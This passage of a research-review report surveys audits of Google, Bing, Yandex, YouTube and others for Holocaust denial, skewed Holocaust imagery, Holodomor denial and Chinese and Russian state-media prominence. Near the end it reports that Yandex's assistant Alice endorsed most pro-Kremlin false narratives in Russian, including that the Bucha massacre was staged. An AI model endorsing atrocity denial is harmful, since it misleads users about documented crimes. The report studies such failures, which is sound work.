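YouTube's recommendations contained little denial, but they also contained little rebuttal. A Google search for "gaskammer-lüge" returned at least eight debunking pages in the top ten, whereas an agent that watched a YouTube video about a denier's trial and let the site choose what came next usually saw nothing that answered the denier's claims. This hardly matters for most viewers, who have not seen any denial that needs an answer. It matters more for someone who has just watched such a video and half believes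 the denier, because the recommendations offer no reason to doubt those claims.

YouTube can also respond to a false claim outside the video by showing a panel of background information from an independent source. The Swiss coders labelled only the videos, so viewers may have seen helpful information that is not included in the figures. However, AI Forensics' *Youtube moderation report* examined 16 of these panels and found uneven coverage across the 83 languages that YouTube supports.

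The audit could have missed denial for several reasons. Many videos lasted an hour or more, so coders who stopped after three minutes may have missed later false claims, as well as rebuttals. Stopping early also weakens the team's finding that falsehoods were less common on YouTube than on Google, where the coders read whole pages. Four starting videos are too few to represent the platform. The agents always took the top recommendation, whereas a person interested in denial would look down the list for a title that appealed to them. Makhortykh, Adam and colleagues presented the YouTube results as work in progress at a conference in July 2023, in *Auditing YouTube algorithms in relation to Holocaust and COVID misinformation*.

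### Whether the profiles were strong enough

The political profiles made almost no difference to what any of the three systems showed. That could mean Google and YouTube don't use what people read elsewhere, or that five website visits were too weak a signal. The agents also searched in private browsing mode, which may have stopped Google from connecting the visits to the searches. Makhortykh and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles were simple and recommend testing longer histories that include activity on the platforms themselves.

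A newer experiment suggests that visits to other sites can affect YouTube after all. Many news sites use Google services that report visits back to the company. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026), Chouaki, Nazir and Siby gave 100 agents a fresh browser and had them watch one sports video. Most then visited 20 news articles, chosen for their political leaning or for false claims, and repeated this daily for five days. Some agents used Chrome, which allowed tracking, and others used Brave, which blocks it.

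In Chrome, the text of the recommended videos became slightly more similar to claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated false. The average similarity score, which has a maximum of 1, rose by 0.0134, but it did not rise in Brave. This is early evidence that tracking affects recommendations, but the effect is small and the score mainly reflects subject matter. A video that debunks a false claim uses much the same words as one that promotes it, so the agents may have received more rebuttals, more falsehoods or both.

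### Does YouTube lead users to extremes?

The Swiss audit found almost no denial in its chains of recommended videos, which seems to contradict the common view that YouTube's recommendations draw people step by step towards extreme videos. Researchers have disagreed about this view since 2019, partly because YouTube changed its system that year and partly because they compare its recommendations with different baselines.

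Much of the early evidence for the common view came from *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected more than 72 million comments on 349 channels and sorted the channels into groups, the most extreme being the alt-right, a loose white supremacist movement. Many people who had at first commented only on milder channels later commented on alt-right ones. The researchers also collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and found that a user with no history could reach alt-right videos through YouTube's channel recommendations, but not through its video recommendations. The study did not establish how many people followed those recommendations, or whether YouTube caused the commenters to move to alt-right channels.

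*Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (Whittaker, Looney and colleagues, 2021) tested personalised recommendations in January and February 2019. Three YouTube accounts subscribed to the same ten far-right and ten apolitical channels. After a week, one account began to watch mostly far-right videos, one watched mostly apolitical videos and one did nothing. YouTube became twice as likely to show the first account extreme videos (those that glorified violence or dehumanised people) and ranked them above moderate ones. A similar test on Reddit found no such effect. The YouTube result is direct evidence that the site responded to far-right viewing with more extreme material, but it rests on one account per condition over two weeks.

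Studies of what people actually watched had different results, even for the years before YouTube's changes. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) followed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no trend towards more extreme videos within a viewing session. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, combined browsing data and surveys from 1,181 people in 2020. A small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment accounted for most views of extremist and similar channels, often reaching them through subscriptions or links from other websites. YouTube rarely recommended these channels to people who did not subscribe to them.

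Viewing records cannot show what the same people would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues estimated this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), using the viewing histories of 125 real users, most of whom watched far-right content. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos so that YouTube would treat them as the same person. One bot then continued with the videos the real user had chosen, while the others followed the recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one in the sidebar. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real user, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. When bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, the far-right recommendations disappeared from the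 sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage.

This result is compatible with that of Whittaker and colleagues. Suppose that 10 per cent of the videos YouTube recommends to a far-right viewer are extreme, compared with 5 per cent for a neutral viewer, and that without recommendations 20 per cent of the far-right viewer's choices would have been extreme. With these invented figures, the far-right viewer's recommendations contain twice the share of extreme videos that the neutral viewer's do, but half the share that the far-right viewer would have chosen. The first comparison is better for testing whether YouTube responds to an interest in extremism, and the second for testing whether it makes that person's viewing worse. The two experiments also took place four years apart, and YouTube says its 2019 changes cut the time people spent watching borderline content and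 harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used logged-in accounts because they found that YouTube recommends differently to people who are logged out. The Swiss chains, which started with almost no viewing history, are therefore weak evidence about what YouTube recommends to a committed denier.

Work from 2026 has moved the dispute towards what YouTube recommends to users with no history, and what its channels produce. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) sent agents with no history to the French news section of YouTube between January and April 2022, ending about five weeks before the Swiss audit began. Among recommended videos from politicians, about 444,000 came from the far left and 151,000 from the far right, but fewer than 1,500 from the moderate left, centre and moderate right combined. The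 imbalance was present at the first step of the recommendation chains and grew only slightly after that. This fits poorly with the idea of a gradual slide, but suggests that a new user can encounter political extremes immediately. Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance may also reflect the supply of videos. The far-left figure includes Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a leading presidential candidate with a large following on YouTube.

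For *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) studied people instead of agents, surveying 1,100 Americans twice, a year apart, about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for a cause. They had complete enough viewing records to compare 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with 286 whose views had stayed stable. The first group watched videos with 13 per cent more language of grievance and 7 per cent more anger, but their exposure to both fell during the year, whereas an escalating feed would have increased it. They found that changes in what channels published mostly drove changes in what people watched, although they did not test the recommendation system itself.

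Audits of YouTube search disagree less. According to Makhortykh and colleagues, Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020) found that some conspiracy queries, such as "chemtrails", returned more videos supporting the theory than opposing it, while many others returned mainly rebuttals. The user's location and demographic details made no difference. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) repeated the test on the same topics and found no significant change in the amount of misinformation in search results. Watching conspiracy videos first did not increase it. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) found more videos opposing false claims about American elections than supporting them. Like the Swiss audit, these studies suggest that search results depend more on the topic and query than on who is searching.

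None of the other studies of recommendations counted Holocaust denial separately. Whittaker and colleagues came closest. They placed "historical revisionism" in a fringe category below their extreme one, and found that YouTube became 1.39 times as likely to recommend fringe videos to the far-right account. They ran that test a few months before YouTube banned Holocaust denial in June 2019. By 2022 YouTube had been deleting such videos for three years, so the Swiss agents may have found so few because the recommendations avoided them or because few were left. The Swiss team could not tell which, because it did not measure how common denial was on YouTube.

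## Which Holocaust pictures search engines show

In the Swiss audit, fewer than 1 per cent of Google's results about the Holocaust promoted a falsehood. But accurate results can still mislead by leaving things out, and the best evidence of this comes from image search. Three audits between 2020 and 2025 recorded which camps, events and people appear when someone searches for pictures of the Holocaust. Mykola Makhortykh of the University of Bern, the Swiss audit's lead author, worked on all three, so they are not independent of one another.

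### Two hundred searches at the same moment

*Algorithmic Auditing, the Holocaust, and Search Engine Bias* (Makhortykh, 2021) describes how 200 virtual agents searched for images of "Holocaust" at the same moment on 26 February 2020, using Baidu, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Google, Yandex and Yahoo. Clean browsers and similar network addresses limited personalisation.

The team needed many agents to allow for randomisation, the shuffling of search results. *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19* (Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa, 2020) reports the shuffling that the team measured on the same day with a search for "coronavirus". One of its measures, the Jaccard index, divides the number of results that two agents share by the number of different results they received between them. If two agents receive 50 results each and share 40, they have 60 different results between them, and the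 index is 40/60, or 0.67. Two agents can also receive the same pages in a different order, so a second measure gives more weight to the top of the list.

The shuffling mostly affected results below the top ten on Google and Bing, but it also reached the top ten on DuckDuckGo and Yandex. Outsiders do not know why the engines do this. They may want to give less prominent sources a chance, or to test which order satisfies users and earns more from advertising. Holocaust pictures may vary less than these results, because the team found more shuffling for "coronavirus", then a new subject, than for established news topics.

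Running about 33 agents on each engine lets researchers distinguish pictures that the engine shows consistently, such as to 30 agents, from those that appear mostly by chance, such as to two. The team kept the 50 most frequent pictures for each engine, so a denial image that only a few users see can drop out of the data. Some agents also fail. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021), another image audit, divided 200 agents among the same six engines, and 178 finished, including 34 on DuckDuckGo but only 21 on Yandex.

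The researchers looked up each picture in the USHMM's online collections or traced it with a reverse image search. They then recorded whether it concerned the Holocaust, which aspect it showed and where it came from.

### What the six engines showed

Between 6 and 35 per cent of the pictures had nothing to do with the Holocaust. Baidu's results were the worst, with many about death metal and exploitation films. On the other engines, the irrelevant pictures mostly showed other atrocities, such as the suppression of the Mau Mau uprising in Kenya in the 1950s. Several engines gave a high rank to a photograph of children behind barbed wire who were not Holocaust victims but Russian children in a Finnish-run camp in Petrozavodsk. Such errors are hard for a casual user to spot, and deniers can present one wrongly labelled photograph as proof that the rest are fake.

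*Hey, Google, is it what the Holocaust looked like?* (Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa, 2021) covers searches in English and Russian. It reports several failures, including pictures that promoted antisemitism and Holocaust denial, but the two most common themes across the engines were commemoration and the liberation of the camps.

The Western engines mostly returned pictures of historical events, including arrests, deportations and liberation. Yandex and Baidu mostly returned pictures of monuments and museums, especially the Memorial to the Murdered Jews of Europe in Berlin and the museum at Auschwitz-Birkenau. Only Google and Baidu returned any pictures of Jewish life before the war, and they returned only a few.

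On every engine except Bing, more than half of the pictures from Nazi camps came from Auschwitz. Bing and DuckDuckGo also favoured Bergen-Belsen and Ebensee, while Yandex and Baidu favoured Dachau and Buchenwald. Half of the engines showed a few pictures of Treblinka, and only Yandex showed Majdanek. Makhortykh found no pictures from Sobibór, Chełmno or Bełżec, which were all major killing centres. Only one or two pictures across all the engines showed the places in Eastern Europe where the Nazis and their collaborators shot Jews, although about a third of the victims died in such massacres.

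Searching in Cyrillic changed some of these results. *Constants and Variables* (Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2023) compares image results for "Holocaust" and "Холокост", the spelling in Russian and Bulgarian, on Bing, Google and Yandex. In 2020 the Cyrillic query returned more pictures of present-day memorials on Google and Yandex, and far fewer of deportations on Bing. It also returned pictures of camps that were missing from the Latin-script results, such as Ravensbrück on Google and Mauthausen on Bing. Auschwitz still came first on all three engines. The agents ran both searches from Germany, so the comparison isolates the effect of the query's language. A user in Moscow might have seen different results.

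### What changed in a year

The team repeated the Latin query on 18 March 2021 with 20 agents on each of the same three engines. *Does it get better with time?* (Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues, 2024) compares the results with data from 27 February 2020, a day after the date given for the six-engine audit. In the table, "historical" photographs are those taken during the Holocaust or just after the camps were liberated. The Auschwitz figures are shares of the pictures from camps.

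| Engine | Historical, 2020 | Historical, 2021 | Auschwitz, 2020 | Auschwitz, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | 98% | 85% | 46% | 55% |
| Google | 85% | 60% | over half | 76% |
| Yandex | under 60% | higher, but under 60% | over half | 72% |

The pictures became more relevant. In 2020, Bing had the highest share of irrelevant pictures of the three engines, at 9 per cent, including at least one of the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar. A year later, every picture on Bing and Yandex concerned the Holocaust. But on Google and Bing, recent photographs of memorials had replaced some of the historical evidence. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that this happened because news sites, which are good at getting their pages to rank well, cover commemorations more than history, and that Holocaust tourism may also have contributed.

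The subjects of Bing's pictures changed most. In 2020 Bing stood out for its pictures of arrests and deportations and showed none of the aftermath of mass murder. By 2021 the aftermath was one of its largest categories. All three engines still showed few pictures of life in the ghettos or of the camps before their liberation. The researchers had also wondered whether Yandex would favour pictures of Ukrainian perpetrators, in line with Kremlin propaganda, but they mention perpetrators only in a few pictures on Google and Bing.

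Two dates are too few to establish a trend, and the samples are small. If half of an engine's 50 pictures show camps, one picture changes a camp's share by 4 percentage points, so the rise in Bing's Auschwitz share could come from two or three pictures. The change in the subjects of Bing's pictures is too large to explain that way. A class that used Bing in 2020 would have seen a noticeably different account of the Holocaust from a class that used it in 2021.

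### Who appears as a victim

*Invisible in Search?* (Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova, 2025), the newest audit, looked at people instead of places. The team searched Google Images for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" from 35 countries, using a virtual private network to simulate each location. They translated the queries into each country's official languages and in some cases another widely used one. The searches produced 88 lists of up to 50 results, 4,381 images in total. Amazon's image-recognition software estimated the sex, age and facial expression of each person. A model from Cohere classified pictures by whether they showed people under arrest, on their way to deportation, in a camp or dead, which the team calls the atrocity context. Its classifications agreed well with an expert's labels (an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect).

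Museums and memorials in Western Europe and the United States often focus their displays on women and children, and many now show victims' lives before and after the genocide. The researchers expected Google to do the same, but most of their hypotheses failed.

| Expectation | Result |
|---|---|
| More women than men | No; women were about 40% of the adults and minors shown |
| More children than men | No; 14.4% of the people appeared to be minors |
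| Women look warmer than men | Partly; more smiles but less calm, with small differences |
| Women show less anger and disgust | No significant difference |
| Most pictures avoid the atrocity context | No; 75.7% of results showed it |
| More pictures of people in countries with more memorial sites | No relationship |
| More pictures of people in countries that lost more victims | The reverse; a moderate negative correlation (−0.41) |
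| Fewer atrocity pictures in countries with more memorial sites | No relationship |
| A country's gender equality affects the share of women | No relationship |

In every country, women made up less than half of the people shown. They also looked younger than the men. About 20 per cent of the female faces appeared to belong to minors, compared with 10 per cent of the male ones, and women outnumbered men only among people who looked younger than about 23. Older women are therefore the group most clearly missing. Makhortykh and colleagues conclude that Google presents the typical victim as an older man, although the average estimated age was only 28.

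The results varied greatly between countries. Every picture for the Hebrew queries in Israel included people, while fewer than 60 per cent did in Sweden and Croatia. Nearly all the Italian results in Italy showed the atrocity context, but fewer than half of the Serbian and Hebrew ones did. The team collected these results by hand instead of with many simultaneous agents, so some of the smaller differences may come from shuffling, but the gap between the Italian results and the Serbian and Hebrew ones is probably real.

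The sex ratio is less certain. Nobody checked whether each person in the pictures was a victim, so the counts may include guards and politicians speaking at memorial ceremonies, many of whom are men. The main regressions also cover about 36,000 people, or roughly eight per image, so one photograph of a crowded men's barracks can outweigh a dozen portraits of women. Counting pictures instead of faces might give a different ratio.

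Makhortykh and colleagues argue that the selection hides crimes specific to women and makes empathy harder, because viewers mainly see victims while they are suffering. This is plausible, but the audit did not test how people react to the pictures.

### How genuine pictures can mislead

Most of the pictures in these audits are genuine, and a search engine that shows thirty of Auschwitz and none of Bełżec makes no false statement. IHRA's definition of distortion fits such a selection only loosely, because it concerns what people say about the Holocaust. Someone who sees the pictures may still come to believe something false, such as that nearly all the victims died in one camp.

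Such a belief could also make denial more persuasive. Deniers have concentrated on Auschwitz, as Irving did in his libel case, and someone who knows of no other killing site may treat doubt about its gas chambers as doubt about the whole genocide. Nobody has shown that image results have this effect. A more direct risk is that journalists and others who know little about the history use image search to illustrate their work, as Makhortykh points out, and so pass the same narrow selection on to their readers.

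Search companies can reasonably argue that people who type the single word "Holocaust" probably expect to see Auschwitz, and that anyone who wants pictures of Treblinka can search for Treblinka. Makhortykh and colleagues accept that these results are to be expected if a search engine's purpose is to show what most users associate with the subject. Asking a company to choose the correct picture of history is also risky. In *No AI After Auschwitz?*, Makhortykh (2023) compares search engines with archives, which also decide what the public can see, and notes that politics has influenced which documents archives release. Governments could put similar pressure on a search engine that openly curated the past.

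The defence works only for people who already know what to look for. A student who has never heard of Bełżec cannot search for it, and a ranking based on familiarity makes the student less likely to learn of it. Auschwitz draws more visitors, who post more photographs, so the engines have more pictures of it to choose from. Urman and colleagues ask whether search engines should repeat the gaps in popular memory or help to close them. For a general query like "Holocaust", helping to close them seems better, because many of the people who type it are presumably trying to learn the basics.

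The supply of photographs explains part of the problem. Ebensee was a relatively small camp, but the media have often reproduced the pictures of its liberated prisoners. No army arrived to photograph survivors at Sobibór. Groups with more survivors also left more testimony. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since many of the pictures of Auschwitz are recent, and anyone can photograph the memorials at Treblinka or Bełżec today.

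### Choosing a baseline

An auditor who calls a selection biased needs to say what an unbiased one would look like. One option is to represent each site in proportion to the number of people killed there. According to USHMM, 2.7 million Jews were killed at the five killing centres, including 925,000 at Treblinka, 434,508 at Bełżec and at least 167,000 each at Sobibór and Chełmno. That leaves about a million for Auschwitz, but its fair share of the pictures depends on which total its deaths are compared with.

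| Basis for comparison | Auschwitz's share |
|---|---|
| Nazi incarceration sites (more than 44,000) | under 0.01% |
| All Jewish victims of the Holocaust | about 17% |
| Jewish victims at the five killing centres | about 37% |
| Google's pictures from camps, March 2021 | 76% |

Google's figure is at least twice as high as any of these baselines, so Auschwitz is over-represented whichever one an auditor uses, though the size of the excess varies. A different kind of baseline, such as Auschwitz's share of surviving photographs or of what the public already knows, might eliminate the excess.

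Death counts don't help auditors decide how many pictures should show a family in Warsaw in 1935, a deportation train or a memorial in Berlin. Auditors could follow museums' choices, as the 2025 study did, but these differ between countries and change over time. After the war, museums favoured the liberation of the camps, and many now give more space to prewar Jewish life. The most informative historical pictures can also be the hardest to justify showing. Perpetrators took many of the atrocity photographs against the victims' will, so a selection that follows the evidence closely may repeat the humiliation the photographers intended.

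Urman and colleagues leave open who should settle these questions, but some faults are clear without an answer. A photograph from a Finnish camp in Petrozavodsk and the cover of a death metal album are wrong for this query under any baseline. The missing killing centres are nearly as clear a fault. If 50 pictures were divided in proportion to the number of victims, Bełżec alone would have three or four.

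## Search results on atrocities that governments dispute

Museums, universities and the German state all defend the historical record of the Holocaust, so a search engine that favors established institutions will usually rank accurate pages first. Favoring them is riskier when a government disputes the record, because the news agencies, broadcasters and official websites it runs may also rank highly. Researchers have audited search results for two such cases, the Soviet famine in Ukraine and China's treatment of the Uyghurs.

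### The dispute over the Holodomor

Millions of people starved in Soviet Ukraine in 1932 and 1933, after Stalin forced peasants onto collective farms. Officials seized grain and stopped Ukrainians from leaving their villages to look for food. The famine, which Ukrainians call the Holodomor, killed the most people in Ukraine, but it also killed people in Kazakhstan, the Volga region and the Kuban, a part of southern Russia where many Ukrainians lived.

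Ukraine recognised the famine of 1932–33 as genocide by law in 2006, and a number of Western countries agree. They hold that the Soviet leadership starved Ukrainians deliberately to break their resistance to collective farming and prevent nationalist uprisings. Russia objects that other parts of the Soviet Union starved too, which would make the famine a crime of the Soviet leadership but not a genocide of Ukrainians. Some Russian writers go further and blame natural causes, or call the famine a Western lie.

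The number of deaths is also disputed. One Ukrainian demographic study estimates 3.9 to 4.5 million, while some Ukrainian officials claim 10 million or more and some Russian historians estimate as few as 1 to 2 million.

### Four search engines on the famine

Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2022), in *Memory, counter-memory and denialism*, compared Bing, DuckDuckGo, Google and Yandex. They ran 64 virtual agents on 27 February 2020 and 20 on 8 May 2021, split equally among the engines and all with Frankfurt IP addresses. Each agent searched for "holodomor" and then for "голодомор", the spelling in both Ukrainian and Russian. For each engine, script and date, the team pooled the agents' top ten results and removed duplicates, which left 208 links to read.

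The coders sorted the pages by their interpretation of the famine:

- *Genocide*: the page recognises the Holodomor as a genocide.
- *Crime*: it blames the Soviet leadership but does not call the famine a genocide, which is close to Russia's official position.
- *Denial*: it says that no crime took place, for example because the famine had natural causes or never happened.
- *Mixed*: it gives several interpretations without clearly preferring one.
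- *None*: it mentions the famine without explaining it.

Two coders separately labelled a quarter of the links and agreed almost perfectly on this question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement).

For the Latin-script query, most results on DuckDuckGo and Yandex recognised a genocide, while Google mainly returned pages that described a debate. Bing mainly returned pages describing a debate in both scripts. Few pages on any engine took the "crime" position. Denial was most visible on Yandex, where 5 of 15 distinct links for the Cyrillic query were denial pages in 2020, and 4 of 13 were in 2021.

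An agent saw only ten of those links at a time, so the share of links containing denial does not directly measure how much denial an agent saw. In 2020 an agent could have received ten results without any denial. In 2021 only nine of the links contained no denial, so every agent that received ten results must have seen at least one page containing denial.

Russia's preferred framing, which compares the Holodomor only with other Soviet famines, was more widespread than denial. The Cyrillic query returned more pages with this framing, especially on Yandex and DuckDuckGo. Such comparisons can be accurate, but Russian historians often use them to argue that Ukrainians were not singled out.

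Most of the denial came from news outlets and social media. For the Cyrillic query, Yandex returned only one page from a fringe website in each round, so a filter against obscure sites would have removed little of the denial. Bing and Yandex also linked to a few antisemitic pages that recognised a genocide and blamed the Jews for it, so the "genocide" label did not guarantee that a page was reliable.

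Official sources also led search engines to return overstated death tolls. Google and Bing often returned pages that put the number of deaths above 10 million, partly because they linked to Ukrainian embassies and other political institutions. A search engine that favors government sources can therefore spread inflated figures from a government that acknowledges the genocide.

Russian politics has probably produced more denial in Cyrillic than in Latin script, but that alone cannot explain why Yandex showed more denial than its competitors did for the same query. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that Yandex gives more weight to user engagement and treats pro-Kremlin outlets as authoritative, while Google prefers independent ones. Their audit could not test either explanation, and it covered only one word, searched from one city.

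### The dispute over Xinjiang

UN experts and human rights groups estimate that China has detained more than a million people, mainly Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, in camps in its Xinjiang region, according to Reuters' *YouTube takes down Xinjiang videos, forces rights group to seek alternative*. Many former detainees describe indoctrination and abuse. The US State Department calls China's treatment of the Uyghurs genocide, according to CyberScoop. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes it as crimes against humanity, which, unlike genocide, do not require proof of intent to destroy a group. China denies any abuse, and its officials have called the charge of genocide "the lie of the century".

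The word "genocide" is a poor test of whether a page about Xinjiang is denial, because a page can document the camps in detail without using the word. The main search study dealt with this problem by classifying publishers instead of pages.

### Chinese state media in the top results

*Winning the Web* (Brandt, Schafer and colleagues, 2022), a report by the Brookings Institution and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, tracked daily search results for 12 terms from 1 November 2021 to 28 February 2022. Seven terms were about Xinjiang and five were about the origins of COVID. The researchers collected the first page of results from Google Search, Google News, Bing Search, Bing News and YouTube, and checked whether each result came directly from an outlet or organisation backed by the Chinese government.

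About 22 per cent of the 41,405 results for the Xinjiang terms did. The table shows on how many days at least one such result reached the first page. News search combines Google News and Bing News, and web search combines Google Search and Bing Search.

| Search term | News search | Web search | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Xinjiang | 106 | 0 | 118 |
| Urumqi, the regional capital | 120 | 0 | 32 |
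| Kashgar, a city in the region | 120 | 47 | 118 |
| Adrian Zenz, a researcher whom Beijing attacks | 119 | 120 | 118 |
| Xinjiang terrorism | 120 | 116 | 118 |
| Xinjiang debunked | 120 | 120 | 118 |

The study lasted 120 days, but the number of YouTube results matches 118 days of collection, so 118 days is probably every day the team checked.

The phrase "Xinjiang debunked", which accounts linked to the Chinese state promote, is a typical data void. The search term "Xinjiang" is not one, because independent newspapers, universities and human rights groups have written a great deal about the region. Chinese state outlets still regularly ranked in the top three results for "Xinjiang" on Bing News and YouTube. On 9 November 2021, for example, they held the second, third, fifth and sixth places on Bing News.

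The gap between results for "Xinjiang" and "Uyghur" shows how much a query's wording matters even when neither word is loaded. Chinese officials used #Xinjiang more than almost any other hashtag in 2021, while their critics tend to write about the Uyghurs. Spelling may also contribute, since Chinese state outlets often write "Uygur". Brandt and colleagues cite a similar finding that searching Google News for "Kiev", the spelling derived from Russian, returned more Russian state media than searching for "Kyiv".

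These figures count results from state outlets, whether or not they deny the abuses. They include a state broadcaster's video about Kashgar's food market but exclude a denial article on an independent website. They also have no baseline for judging whether search amplified state outlets. If those outlets published half of all new English-language stories about Xinjiang that winter, a quarter of the news results would be less than their share. The study does show that anyone who looked for news about Xinjiang was likely to find an account from the government accused of the abuses, listed among ordinary journalism.

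### How frequent publishing and syndication raise state media

News searches appear to favour recent articles, which gives an advantage to whoever publishes most often. Suppose a state agency publishes four stories about Xinjiang every day and a foreign newspaper publishes one investigation a month. On most days, a news search limited to the past week would cover 28 state stories and none from the newspaper. An ordinary web search has no such cut-off, and the investigation can attract links for years. This would explain why state media appeared for "Xinjiang" on 106 days in news search but never in web search.

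"Western media and think tanks aren't producing content every day about Xinjiang," Bret Schafer, one of the report's lead authors, told The Wall Street Journal. Chinese state outlets do, because their funding lets them publish regardless of the news cycle. They also have no paywalls, which may bring them more readers. State media made up about 8 per cent of results on COVID, a smaller share than for Xinjiang. Brandt and colleagues suggest this was because reliable outlets were covering the pandemic constantly and the platforms had worked harder to protect health information.

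Syndication puts state articles on websites that look independent. Xinhua, China's state news agency, has agreements that let foreign outlets republish its stories. The team matched headlines and found 19 outlets in 16 countries that had reposted Chinese state articles. Counting them would raise the number of state media results by nearly 10 per cent. One was the *Helsinki Times*, which has a section for *China Daily* articles. Its article "Witnessing the real Xinjiang, foreign diplomats debunk lies" appeared in web results for "Xinjiang debunked" on almost every day of the study. The method finds only exact copies of a headline, so it probably missed other reposts.

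The same thing happens on YouTube through influencers. When the team also counted videos from 16 accounts that Australian researchers had linked to Beijing, the number of state-affiliated videos in the top results rose by 27 per cent, from 3,568 to 4,522. The practice continues, and *How China is covertly using Western influencers in Xinjiang* (Whipling, 2026) describes state-funded tours, coordinated hashtags and cash competitions for foreigners.

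None of this proves that Beijing set out to manipulate search rankings. Brandt and colleagues say the results could be a by-product of the volume and freshness of the content, and the effect on readers is much the same either way.

### YouTube's removal of Atajurt's videos

A few months before that study began, YouTube temporarily shut down the channel of Atajurt Kazakh Human Rights, one of the largest collections of evidence against the Chinese government's account. The group, founded by the Xinjiang-born activist Serikzhan Bilash, had published nearly 11,000 videos since 2017, with more than 120 million views in total. Many were testimonies from people whose relatives had disappeared in Xinjiang.

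YouTube issued the first two strikes against the channel on 30 April 2021, according to Bilash's brother Amantay, who ran it. Introvigne quotes his account in *Kazakhstan YouTube channel of human rights defenders attacked*. Users had reported twelve videos for "cyberbullying and harassment", and on 15 June YouTube blocked the whole channel. It restored the channel on 18 June, after Reuters asked about the block.

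YouTube then cited a different rule, its ban on personally identifiable information, because some speakers had held up identity cards to prove they were related to the missing people. It asked Atajurt to blur the cards. The group hesitated because the cards helped make the testimony credible.

YouTube restored most of the removed videos after appeals, but some were still missing in late June, according to SoyaCincau's *Why did YouTube remove videos about human rights abuse in Xinjiang, China?* (2021). Atajurt also received automated messages saying that videos might promote violent criminal organisations. YouTube told Reuters that these messages had nothing to do with the content, but kept the videos private so that the group could edit them. By then Atajurt had copied about 975 videos to Odysee, a much smaller site. Kazakh authorities had repeatedly confiscated Atajurt's hard disks, so YouTube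 held the only complete collection.

Atajurt believes that pro-China groups organised the complaints against its channel. Its representatives gave Reuters videos that they said taught viewers how to report the channel. The videos are good evidence of a campaign, but they do not show that the number of reports triggered the block. Activists who document abuses in other countries have complained of similar treatment, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and Facebook has removed testimony from the Rohingya.

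The privacy rule has a sound purpose, since publishing an identity card can expose a family to retaliation. But the speakers had chosen to show their cards. YouTube makes exceptions to some rules for educational and documentary videos, but it decided that these did not qualify. The rule penalised witnesses for proving who they were, which they had to do because they had no institution behind them. It causes little trouble for a state broadcaster, whose viewers already know who is speaking.

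### The limits of ranking by source

Google's preference for authoritative sites works well for the Holocaust, judging by the Swiss audit. The same preference can fail for Xinjiang, because Xinhua is a large news agency with partners around the world and meets most formal tests of an established source. Those tests matter less than whether the government accused of the crime controls the publisher.

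The search company may also be under that government's influence. Yandex's AI assistant, Alice, is an extreme example. In January 2026, the research group Policy Genome published a test of six AI models on seven false narratives about the war in Ukraine. One was that the 2022 Bucha massacre, in which Russian troops killed Ukrainian civilians, was staged. Euronews (2026) reports that Alice refused to answer in English, but according to Res Publica, it endorsed six of the seven narratives in Russian. Seven questions are a small sample, but the difference between the languages is too large to dismiss.

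Companies outside a government's reach can demote its outlets. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Google removed Russian state-funded publishers from Google News, YouTube blocked their channels worldwide, and Microsoft's Bing showed links to the state outlets RT and Sputnik only when users were clearly looking for them. The companies did not apply most of these measures to Chinese outlets.

*SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset, suggests that such lists catch only part of the problem. It uses searches from January 2024 on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo. The queries covered 20 pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages, with a neutral and a slanted wording for each. Trained coders read 2,183 of the pages and found that 18 per cent supported the narrative. The share was 36 per cent for Russian and 8 per cent for Hindi.

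The team then tested a list of known Russian propaganda sites. The list caught only 35 per cent of the supporting pages, and most of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative. Of the 251 supporting pages it missed, 69 per cent were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions on Russia were hurting Europe.

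That example also shows why the 18 per cent figure does not measure falsehood. Many economists might dispute the commentary, but it expresses an opinion about policy, whereas pages that deny a massacre make a false factual claim. The list would probably work better against denial of a specific atrocity if state outlets publish most of that denial, but nobody has tested this.

*Search Results Supporting Russian Propaganda on Russian and Western Search Engines* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk in which Makhortykh reported that wording also affected these results, with slanted queries returning somewhat more pages supporting Russian propaganda, especially on Yandex and Google. The user's region made no difference, and neither did the language of the query, unless it was Russian.

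Governments can also imitate trusted sources. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Infiltrates AI and Search Engines With Massive Fabricated News Network* summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked documents, which describe an alleged Russian plan to create fake reference sites, news outlets and research centres. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian government project, so it has an interest in the story.

Makhortykh and colleagues suggest giving educational sites more weight than news, or adding a notice when a subject is in dispute. The first idea fits their finding that educational sites covered the Holodomor with more nuance. A notice is riskier, because it would let a government cast doubt on any atrocity just by disputing it, and a list of disputed subjects could end up including the Holocaust.

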